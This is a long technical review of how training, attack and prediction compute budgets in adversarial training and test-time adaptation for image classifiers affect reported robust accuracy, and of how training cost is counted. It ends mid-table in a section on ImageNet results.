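# Compute budgets in adversarial training and test-time adaptation, and their effect on reported robustness

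## How adversarial training and test-time adaptation work

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to resist inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. The developer attacks the model throughout training and trains it to give the right answer anyway. Test-time adaptation changes the model or its input after training, while the model is making predictions. Both methods need more computation than an ordinary model, and the developer chooses how much to use. Those choices affect published robustness figures, sometimes by improving the model and sometimes by making the test easier.

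Most of this research is about image classifiers, and much of it uses the CIFAR-10 dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by moving its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. They attributed the effect to small changes adding up across many inputs. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε*mn*. A CIFAR-10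 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 in this way shifts the output by about 96*m*.

The figure of 8/255 is the usual perturbation limit (ε) on CIFAR-10. The attacker may change each pixel value, on its scale of 0 to 255, by up to 8 levels in either direction. Researchers pick a limit small enough that the true label should stay the same. They often call this limit a "budget" too, but it restricts how far the attacker may move the input, not how long the attacker may compute.

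The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%. Finding a harmful change requires a search, which takes computation, whereas random noise takes almost none to produce.

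Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. *S* is the set of changes δ within the perturbation limit. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change in *S* that makes the loss largest. The developer then solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data.

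Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so developers approximate it with a few gradient steps, then update the weights as though the result were the true worst case. Danskin's theorem would justify this if the attack found the maximum and the loss were smooth. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

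### One attack step on one pixel

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one rule:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the image back within the limit.

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2 and can change each pixel value by at most 8, all on the 0–255 scale. The attack can therefore move a pixel value of 120 anywhere between 112 and 128, and its random starting point might be 125.

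1. The gradient for this pixel is +0.003. Only the sign counts, so the value rises by the full step, to 127.
2. The attacker computes the gradient again on the altered image. It is still positive, and the value rises to 129. That is outside the limit, so the projection sets it to 128.
3. The other pixels have moved in the meantime, and the gradient here is now −0.0004. The value drops to 126, moving just as far as it did for the much larger gradient in the first step.

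All 3,072 values go through this at once. For this kind of limit, projection means clipping each value to its allowed range, and to 0–255 so that the result remains an image. Step size and step count also depend on each other. For example, seven steps of 2 change a pixel value by at most 14 levels, so a pixel that starts at 112 cannot reach 128.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full size ε:

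$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM moves the same pixel straight from 120 to 128, or to 112 if the gradient is negative, and stops there. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this is exactly the worst change, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. In a deep network the signs can change along the way, as in the third step above, and FGSM cannot adjust to that. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the best possible attack.

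### The training loop and the TRADES loss

During training, the model processes images in groups called batches. For each batch, the developer runs the attack, computes the loss on the attacked images and changes the weights once, which is called an update. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) used batches of 128 images in its CIFAR-10 experiments, so each epoch took 391 updates and the full run of 100 epochs took about 39,000. Each update required ten training attack steps (*K* = 10), each with its own forward and backward pass through the network, and these steps account for most of the running time.

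Epochs are an awkward unit when developers train on synthetic images, because a model may see each image only once. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) therefore count samples instead in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, where 5 million samples equal 100 traditional CIFAR-10 epochs.

Many recipes add weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ that training is changing, the developer keeps a second set and nudges it after every update:

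$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

Evaluation uses the averaged weights. Bartoldson and colleagues set τ = 0.995, so the last few hundred updates dominate the average. Averaging adds almost no computation.

Two scores describe the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly; robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. (Some papers give errors instead. The 43.2% robust error in Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, is a robust accuracy of 56.8%.) The two scores tend to pull against each other, and Zhang and colleagues designed a loss, TRADES, that lets the developer set the balance. They split robust error into two parts: images the model gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed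 change can push them across. The loss has a term for each:

$$L(f(x), y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference *D* between the model's predictions for the clean and the attacked image, whatever the label. The original paper writes the weight β as 1/λ. Later work, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), usually takes *D* to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Unlike the attack above, the attack within TRADES maximises this divergence instead of the loss on the correct label. It has to start from a tiny random shift, because at the clean image the two predictions agree and the gradient is zero.

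The weight β has a large effect on both robust and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Changing β can therefore improve robustness without extra computation, which is a reason to read robust and clean accuracy together.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

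Strictly, a model is robust on an image only if it answers correctly for every allowed change. No attack tries them all. It proposes one change, or a few, and if none of them fools the model the image counts as safe:

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{true robust accuracy}$$

A weak attack misses errors that a stronger one would find, and each miss raises the measured robust accuracy. The measurement can err only upward, because every successful attack produces an actual counterexample. Computing the exact robust accuracy is infeasible in general. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard for the usual perturbation limits, even with a single-layer network. Certification methods instead prove a lower bound, which is often very loose.

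The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model depended on the attack used to test it. With the same weights, the model scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps, and 45.8% under twenty.

However, more steps do not always help, because an attack can also fail if it uses the wrong loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the standard loss can round to zero in floating-point arithmetic, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a defence with 81.3% clean accuracy. An improved version of PGD using the standard loss reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, while the same search using a loss that ignores the scale of the model's outputs reduced it to 41.2%.

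Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, now the standard evaluation attack for robust image classifiers. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as safe only if all four fail on it. The settings, including the number of iterations, are fixed in advance so that a defence's designers cannot tune them in their favour. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the models. The model that Mądry's group had released had a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

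RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up in 2020, uses AutoAttack scores. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at the 8/255 limit. Their mean clean accuracy was 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The highest AutoAttack score was 75.28%.

Even these scores are upper bounds, and the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest score from any attack. On the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the second column reverses the order at the top. MeanSparse, which adds a component to an existing robust model, reaches 44.78% under AutoAttack, against 42.67% for the model it builds on. An attack that takes the added component into account lowers MeanSparse to 42.25%, just below the original model. A similar reversal may be occurring on CIFAR-10, where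 Bunzel names a MeanSparse model as the most robust by AutoAttack score, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place on the leaderboard to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues.

### Adaptation at prediction time

All of the models so far are static: once training ends, their weights stay fixed and they take each input as it comes. With test-time adaptation, some optimisation runs during prediction. The correct label is unknown at that point, so the optimisation needs an objective *U* that works without one, for example how well the model performs on an auxiliary task whose answer the image itself supplies. One adaptation step then changes either the input or the weights:

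$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\nabla_x U \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta U$$

where η is the step size. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, call the first kind input purification and the second model adaptation. Purification looks a good deal like PGD in reverse, with gradient steps on the image that are meant to undo an attacker's work. Some methods replace the hand-written objective with a generative model that redraws the input, and others adjust the network's internal activations.

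People use test-time adaptation for two different purposes, one of which is defence. An evaluator testing a defence should assume that the attacker knows about the adaptation and plans around it. This makes testing hard because the attacker has to compute gradients through every adaptation step, and gradients through long optimisation loops tend to vanish, explode or not exist. RobustBench excludes models that run an optimisation loop during prediction for this reason, so its scores describe static models.

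The other purpose is to cope with natural changes, such as blur, sensor noise or bad weather, that make incoming images differ from the training data. Because nobody chooses these changes to cause errors, researchers measure average accuracy over many types and severities of corruption. They do not need to search for a worst case, so the upper-bound problem described above does not arise. A common technique adapts batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals by their mean and spread. A static model uses values stored during training, while an adaptive one can recompute them from incoming images, so the number and size of the batches matter as well as the number of steps.

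### Three compute budgets

Three separate amounts of computation are in play, and a paper may be generous with one and sparing with another.

| Compute budget | What it pays for | Main settings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Attacks on the training images and updates to the weights, once per model | Epochs, batch size, training attack steps (*K*) | Zhang and colleagues: 100 epochs, batches of 128, *K* = 10 |
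| Evaluation attack | The search for errors in the finished model | Type of attack, iterations, restarts from new random points | Mądry and colleagues: 20 PGD steps |
| Prediction | Every input the model handles in use | Adaptation steps, number and size of batches | Defences in Croce, Gowal and colleagues: up to 40 gradient steps |

Increasing the computation used for training and increasing the computation used for the evaluation attack can move reported robust accuracy in opposite directions. More training computation may make the model harder to fool, which raises its robust accuracy. Using less computation for the attack also raises robust accuracy, but without changing the model. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model improved or the attack used less computation.

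Unlike adversarial training, test-time adaptation uses extra compute for every prediction. For the nine adaptive defences that Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined, a prediction took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the underlying static model. Evaluating these defences properly also takes more compute, since each attack iteration has to run the whole adaptation again. Against a defence with 40 adaptation steps, an attack of 100 iterations needs 4,000 adaptation steps for a single image, and an evaluator without enough compute for that will be tempted to use a weaker attack.

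## How the cost of adversarial training is counted

A training recipe determines most of the computation involved, so a reader can estimate a model's training compute without running anything. The natural unit is a pass through the network. A forward pass turns an image into a prediction, and a backward pass computes the gradients of the loss. Ordinary training makes one of each per image, and adversarial training adds another pair for every attack step.

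### From the recipe to a number of passes

The CIFAR-10 recipe of Zhang and colleagues makes 391 updates per epoch, or 39,100 over 100 epochs. Each update includes ten training attack steps (*K* = 10), which take one forward-backward pass each, and an eleventh pass to change the weights. The full run therefore takes 430,100 passes over a batch, compared with 39,100 for ordinary training.

With *E* epochs, *n* training images, batches of *B* images and a cost *c* for one forward-backward pass on one image, the general formula is:

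$$\text{cost} \;=\; E \cdot \frac{n}{B} \cdot B \cdot (K+1) \cdot c \;=\; E\,n\,(K+1)\,c$$

Batch size does not change the amount of arithmetic per epoch. Doubling it to 256 would cut the number of updates per epoch to 196, but each update would process twice as many images. Batch size does affect how often the weights are updated, how much memory the run needs and how fully it uses the graphics processor (GPU), so two runs with the same amount of arithmetic can differ in both robustness and running time.

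### Why eleven passes cost nine times as much

For ten attack steps, Bartoldson and colleagues give a factor of 9. It would be 11 if all the passes took the same amount of compute.

A backward pass computes two gradients for each layer, one for its input and one for its weights. The input gradient is needed to compute the gradients of earlier layers. Each gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the layer's forward pass, so a full forward-backward pass takes about as much compute as three forward passes. An attack step changes only the image, so it can skip the weight gradients and take about as much compute as two forward passes.

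The TRADES loss takes more compute than the standard adversarial training loss. Its attack needs an extra forward pass to get the model's prediction for the clean image. The loss uses both the clean and the adversarial image, so the update needs a forward and a backward pass on each. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the update takes the equivalent of six forward passes, compared with three for the standard loss.

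| What the count assumes | Attack | Update | Total forward passes | Multiple of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass computes all gradients | 30 | 3 | 33 | 11 |
| Attack steps skip the weight gradients | 20 | 3 | 23 | 7.7 |
| The same, with the TRADES loss | 21 | 6 | 27 | 9 |

Skipping the weight gradients lowers the factor by 3.3, and TRADES raises it by 1.3. Of the 27 forward passes, the ten attack steps account for 20 (74%) and the extra work on clean images accounts for 4 (15%). Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the code could avoid one of those four by reusing the attack's clean prediction in the loss, which would lower the factor to 8.7.

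Writing *F* for the cost of one forward pass on one image, the finer formulas are:

$$\text{standard loss: } E\,n\,(2K+3)\,F \qquad\qquad \text{TRADES: } E\,n\,(2K+7)\,F$$

The correction matters when comparing recipes with different values of *K*. By the simple count, ten-step training takes 5.5 times as much compute as single-step training (11 passes against 2). By the finer count, it takes 4.6 times as much (23 against 5), so the simple count slightly overstates the compute advantage of single-step methods.

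Converting passes into operations requires knowing the size of the network. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives 10.5 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) per forward pass for WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture in this field, and 77.6 billion for the larger WideResNet-70-16. On the smaller network, 100 epochs of ten-step TRADES take about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and ordinary training takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷. Using the larger network multiplies either figure by 7.4, nearly as much as switching from ordinary to adversarial training does.

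Other researchers have begun to reuse the multiplier of 27. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) estimates training cost by multiplying the operations in one forward pass by 27 and by the number of training images. This works for ten attack steps with TRADES, provided that each image is counted once per epoch. With seven steps and the standard loss, the multiplier would be 17.

### How much TRADES adds

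TRADES adds the same amount of computation regardless of the number of attack steps *K*, so its share of the total shrinks as *K* grows. Debenedetti and colleagues report that on WideResNet-28-10 the TRADES loss multiplies the operations per epoch by 1.3 with one attack step, but by only 1.08 with ten.

Those figures do not quite fit the count above. Four extra forward passes would multiply the compute by 1.8 with one attack step (from 5 to 9) and by 1.17 with ten (from 23 to 27). Debenedetti and colleagues describe only one extra forward pass, which would give 1.2 and 1.04. Their reported figures lie between the two counts, so the exact overhead probably depends on how the code handles the clean image. On either count, TRADES adds fairly little compute to training that already uses ten attack steps.

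The two teams also count backward passes differently. The profiling tool that Debenedetti and colleagues used could not measure them, so they assumed that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. If they applied this to the attack steps too, they counted a ten-step attack as equivalent to 30 forward passes, where Bartoldson and colleagues counted 20. The two papers' operation totals for the same training run may therefore differ by about a third.

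### Five measures of cost

Operations are only one way to state a cost. Papers also report time, memory and energy, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | Additions, multiplications and other elementary operations | Time spent moving data or waiting |
| Wall-clock time | Hours from start to finish | The number and type of GPUs |
| GPU-hours | Hours multiplied by the number of GPUs | The type of GPU and how busy it was |
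| Peak memory | The most GPU memory in use at any moment | How long the run lasts |
| Energy | Power multiplied by time | How much of the figure comes from the hardware and how much from the method |

The argument for counting FLOPs is that they don't depend on the machine. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which uses them to compare attacks on language models, argues that different GPUs and software can change wall-clock time by orders of magnitude without making an attack any harder. It adds that FLOPs can be converted to time, energy or money by a conversion factor for each, so ranking attacks by any of these should give the same order as ranking them by FLOPs.

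That last step is valid only if the factor is the same for every method compared, and often it isn't. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) reports timings for variants of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on an A100 GPU. Splitting the network's large matrix multiplications into smaller ones significantly reduced the number of operations but made it run slower. Removing its batch normalisation layers made it much faster, although the number of operations was almost unchanged. The GPU spent much of its time fetching and storing data, which an operation count does not include.

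There is also no reliable way to predict running time from FLOPs. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on convolution layers, using an RTX 4090, which is much more powerful than the original laptop GPU. Layers with equal FLOPs still took different times. The earlier study had proposed a formula for predicting the time from the FLOPs, but on the newer GPU the measured times jumped and oscillated in ways the formula did not predict. Barba Roque and Cruz also found that the formula counted a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while the code published with it left out the factor of two. Readers comparing FLOPs across papers therefore also need to check how the operations were counted.

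Operation counts can also misstate how much time adversarial training saves. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed to adversarially train language models used as classifiers. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they estimated 31.5% fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs) per training step and measured 31.8% less time. On a model with 3 billion parameters, they estimated 41% fewer FLOPs but measured only 12.7% less time. They attribute the gap to fixed overheads such as starting each GPU operation, synchronising and moving data. FLOPs still put the three methods they timed in the right order, but overstated the gain on the larger model by a factor of about three.

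### When two measures disagree about which method is cheaper

Sometimes the order itself changes. Cortes, Juiz and Bermejo (2026), in *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures*, trained seven image classifiers, without attacks, on the same pair of P100 GPUs:

| Network | FLOPs per forward pass | Training time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 8.9 billion | 38,304 s | 2.58 kWh |
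| ViT-B/16 | 33.7 billion | 32,680 s | 3.03 kWh |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.7 billion | 9,935 s | 0.83 kWh |

ConvNeXt-Tiny uses fewer operations and less energy than ViT-B/16 but takes longer to run. Its main operation often leaves the GPUs waiting for data, so they draw less power, about 242 watts for the pair compared with 333 for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/32 needs almost the same number of operations as ConvNeXt-Tiny but uses less than a third of the energy. Cortes and colleagues ran each network once on a single type of GPU, the P100, which is old and has slow memory by current standards, so the gaps may well be smaller on newer hardware.

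The measures agree better within one family of networks. Debenedetti and colleagues trained only WideResNets, and their electricity use rose almost in proportion to the number of operations. FLOPs therefore work reasonably well for comparing two values of *K* on the same network but poorly for comparing a convolutional network with a transformer.

Unlike the other measures of cost, peak memory does not grow with the number of attack steps, because the steps run one after another and can reuse the same space, so more steps make a run longer without requiring a larger GPU. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports the same peak, 1.39 GB, for single-step FGSM training and for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging. Ranking methods by memory can therefore reverse their ranking by time. Plain PGD training was among the slowest methods tested (6,954 seconds) but needed the least memory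 (1.30 GB), while FGSM-MEP-CS, a single-step method, took less than a third of the time but needed 3.66 GB.

Weight averaging doubles the memory needed for the weights, but on Pan and Yao's small network it raised the total memory for PGD training by only 7%, because the second copy of the weights is small compared with everything else the GPU has to hold. Debenedetti and colleagues' remark that weight averaging doubles memory is therefore accurate for the weights but not for the total in this case.

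Wall-clock time and GPU-hours can also rank the same two jobs differently. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes an adversarial training run that took about 9 hours on four H100 GPUs, and a robustness test of the same kind of model that took about 24 hours on one. The test took longer but used fewer GPU-hours, about 24 compared with about 36 for training.

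GPU-hours on different hardware are hard to compare. Debenedetti and colleagues needed more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, or over 1,500 GPU-hours, to train one large WideResNet for 400 epochs with ten-step TRADES. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports 1 hour 22 minutes on a newer GH200 for a small ResNet-18 trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues. The hours alone do not show how much of the difference comes from the network, the recipe or the chip. For this reason, the canaries paper does not compare running times across GPU types. Its times exclude queueing for a machine but still varied by about 5% between runs.

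Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, suggest a compromise called reference system time. The researcher measures the average time per update on one reference machine and multiplies it by the number of updates, wherever the actual training took place. For the CIFAR-10 recipe above, that means timing perhaps a thousand updates and scaling up to 39,100. The result is in hours, and everyone who uses the same reference machine can compare results. They add that the learning rate has to finish its decay exactly when the budget runs out, because stopping a slower method partway through its schedule to match a faster one's hours makes it look worse than it is.

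Energy figures also depend on assumptions. Debenedetti and colleagues multiplied the sampled power draw of their GPUs by the training time, then by 1.58, the 2018 global average for data centres, to cover cooling and other overheads. For carbon emissions, they assumed an American electricity supply. The same run would get a much lower figure in an efficient data centre on a cleaner grid.

### What the totals leave out

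All of these measures usually describe one successful training run. Several other expenses stay outside.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained some models on a million synthetic images but did not count the compute used to make the images or train the generator. They reasoned that pre-trained generators are freely available, that generating the images takes little compute compared with training, and that many runs can share them. This reasoning is convincing for their own experiments, which reused the same images many times. It is weaker for the recipe of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose scaling-law runs used nearly every image only once. Their better generators take 18 or 20 steps per image, each with at least one pass through the generator. If such a pass took about as much compute as a forward pass through the classifier, making an image would take around 20 units of compute and training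 on it 27. Generation would then add little compute per run only if many runs shared the images.

Checking the model during training also takes computation. Debenedetti and colleagues excluded this from their operation count, although they decided when to stop training by testing the model with a 40-step PGD attack. At two forward passes per step, running that attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 800,000 forward passes. An epoch of ten-step TRADES takes 1.35 million, so a full check after every epoch would add 59% to the training computation. They used only part of the test set, which reduces the added computation proportionally.

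The largest omission is probably the runs that never reach the paper, including failed runs and the search for good settings. Figures for whole projects come mostly from outside robustness research:

- In the development of a family of language models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) attributes 82.2% of GPU-hours to searches, failed runs and other experiments, so that the final runs alone understate the footprint about fivefold.
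- For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) puts final training at less than 4% of all computation, and debugging and failed runs at almost 14%.
- *Investigating the Performance and Energy Costs of Replicating Band-Split RNN* (2026), an attempt to reproduce a system that separates music into its parts, used more than 53 times the energy of training its best model.

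The ratios vary too widely for any of them to serve as a correction for a CIFAR-10 classifier. But each trial run takes several times more compute with adversarial training, and a team that tries twenty settings before publishing one has used far more compute than the formula gives for the published run.

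## Attack iterations during training

Halving the number of training attack steps (*K*) from ten to five cuts computation by about 43%, so researchers have looked for the smallest number that still produces a robust model. Training with more steps should make a model harder to fool, because a longer attack finds a more harmful change to each image. Experiments support this for very short attacks. Above about ten steps the gains are usually small, though how small depends on the step size and the rest of the training recipe.

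### Step size and reach

An attack with *K* steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most *K*α. At a limit of ε = 8/255, *K*α must be at least 16/255 (2ε) for the attack to get from any random start to any allowed value. Steps beyond that let the attack change direction when the gradient changes sign.

Raising *K* at a fixed step size therefore increases both the attack's reach and the number of corrections. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) compares two CIFAR-10 models, one trained with the seven steps of 2/255 that Mądry's group had used and the other with two steps of 8/255. The two-step attack has slightly more reach (16 levels against 14), and training with it takes about 41% as much computation, counting 2*K* + 3 forward passes per image.

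| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | 2 steps of 8 | 7 steps of 2 | 20 steps of 2 | 100 steps of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of 2/255 | 88.0% | 57.0% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| 2 steps of 8/255 | 88.2% | 56.9% | 53.2% | 50.5% | 46.7% | 46.2% |

The seven-step attack is stronger, lowering both models' accuracy by about two to three points more than the two-step attack did. Yet training with the two-step attack instead of the seven-step one lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack by only one point. This led Wang and Zhang to doubt that stronger training attacks necessarily produce more robust models. They suggested that robustness comes from small gradients instead. The average squared gradient on test images was 3.8 for an adversarially trained model and 395 for an undefended one. Their idea is hard to test with PGD alone, because small gradients can also make PGD fail.

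Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a direct measure of how well an attack has done its job:

$$c(x^k) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert_1 \;-\; \langle x^k - x^0,\; \nabla_x L\rangle$$

Here *x*⁰ is the clean image, *x*ᵏ is the image after *k* steps, and the gradient is taken at *x*ᵏ. The formula estimates how much more the attacker could increase the loss by moving elsewhere within the limit, if the gradient stayed the same. A pixel with a gradient of +0.003 that sits 6 levels above its original value contributes 0.003 × (8 − 6) = 0.006, and the same pixel at the limit of 8 levels contributes nothing. A total of zero means that, according to the gradient, no move within the limit would increase the loss further.

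Two sets of experiments on CIFAR-10 used this measure. The first kept the step size at ε/6 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 40, and the trained models were about equally robust. Twelve steps of ε/6 already give a reach of 2ε. The second kept the number of steps fixed and varied their size. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust models and steps of ε/8 the least robust. The paper gives the number of steps as 20 in one place and 10 in another. A lack of reach would explain the poor result for ε/8 only if the number was 10, since 10 steps of that size reach 1.25ε and 20 reach 2.5ε.

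A more recent approach is to adapt the step size during the attack. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a fixed size as brittle, because small steps waste computation and large ones can make the attack diverge. Its method estimates from successive gradients how sharply the loss surface curves, uses the estimate to set a step, and shrinks that step until it raises the loss enough. Each rejected step requires another evaluation of the loss, so *K* no longer exactly determines the amount of computation.

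### How robust accuracy changes with *K*

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, reported accuracy and time for several values of *K*. They trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a single RTX 2080 Ti and tested each model with 20 PGD steps. The last column of the table scales their ten-step time by 2*K* + 3.

| *K* | Clean | Robust (20 PGD steps) | Measured minutes | Minutes predicted from *K* = 10 |
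|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.95% | 41.38% | 785 | 793 |
| 5 | 85.24% | 43.55% | 1,140 | 1,146 |
| 10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 | – |

The predicted times are within about 1% of the measured ones, so the pass count predicts time very well for a fixed network on one GPU. Going from three steps to ten added 5.7 points of robust accuracy and took 2.6 times as long. With the TRADES loss, the same change added only 2.4 points, from 54.20% to 56.60%.

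These figures may exaggerate the value of extra steps. The paper doesn't list a step size for these runs, stating only that they use the original authors' code and recommended settings. If the step size stayed at 2/255, three steps could change a pixel by at most 6/255, so an attack starting from the clean image could not reach the perturbation limit. Part of the gain from *K* = 3 to *K* = 10 would then come from larger perturbations, which a larger step size could have produced without extra steps.

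The ablation in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) avoids this problem by reducing the step size as *K* grows, to a minimum of 0.007 (about 1.8/255). It covers CIFAR-10 alone and CIFAR-10 with additional unlabelled images.

| *K* | Step size (levels) | Reach (levels) | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, with extra images | Compute relative to *K* = 10 |
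|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 47.75% | 53.93% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 47.91% | 55.49% | 0.48 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 14 | 50.05% | 57.93% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 29 | 51.31% | 58.87% | 1.52 |

Robust accuracy rises slowly with each row in both columns. Going from 10 steps to 16 takes 52% more computation and adds about half a percentage point. Repeated runs at *K* = 10 varied by about a quarter of a point, so the gain is probably real, but it isn't far above the variation between runs.

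The step-size rule does not hold reach constant either. With training on CIFAR-10 alone, robust accuracy rose by only 0.16 points between two and four steps, where reach stays at 10 levels, and by 2.14 points between four and eight steps, where reach also grew. (The paper's text gives the second gain as 2.59, which does not match its table.) This suggests that the increase in reach accounts for much of the gain. With extra images, though, doubling the steps at constant reach added 1.56 points, so additional steps can also help when reach does not grow.

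*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) supports the same conclusion. In its experiments, attacks with more steps also used smaller steps, and training with about five steps was nearly as good as training with 30.

These results are all from 2020 or earlier, and newer ablations of *K* are scarce. One appears in *TAET* (2025), which trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 where some classes have far fewer images than others. The scores are AutoAttack accuracies averaged over the classes:

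| *K* | AutoAttack accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.77% | 54 |
| 10 | 31.17% | 85 |
| 30 | 33.17% | 208 |
| 40 | 32.20% | 270 |

The gain of 11 points between five and ten steps is far larger than in the other studies, probably because five steps were too small to use the full perturbation allowed. The paper gives 2/255 as its standard step size, but its ten-step results are identical to those it reports for 1/255 in a separate comparison, which suggests that it used 1/255 here too. At that size, five steps can change a pixel by at most 5 of the permitted 8 levels. In the step-size comparison, the model trained with steps of 3/255 scores 37.74% under AutoAttack but 36.20% under plain PGD. The AutoAttack figure is probably a misprint, since plain PGD should be the easier attack to withstand.

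Training attacks still commonly use ten steps of 2/255, for a combined step length of 20/255. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026) both use this setting.

### When a short attack leaves no robustness at all

On CIFAR-10, cutting *K* from ten to two or three lowers robust accuracy by a few points. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) found that on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, the loss can range from slight to total. They trained ResNet-152 models with 5, 10, 20 or 30 attack steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, then tested them with 2,000 steps. Their attacks push each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, so the scores are not comparable with those on CIFAR-10.

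| Training recipe | *K* = 30 | *K* = 20 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
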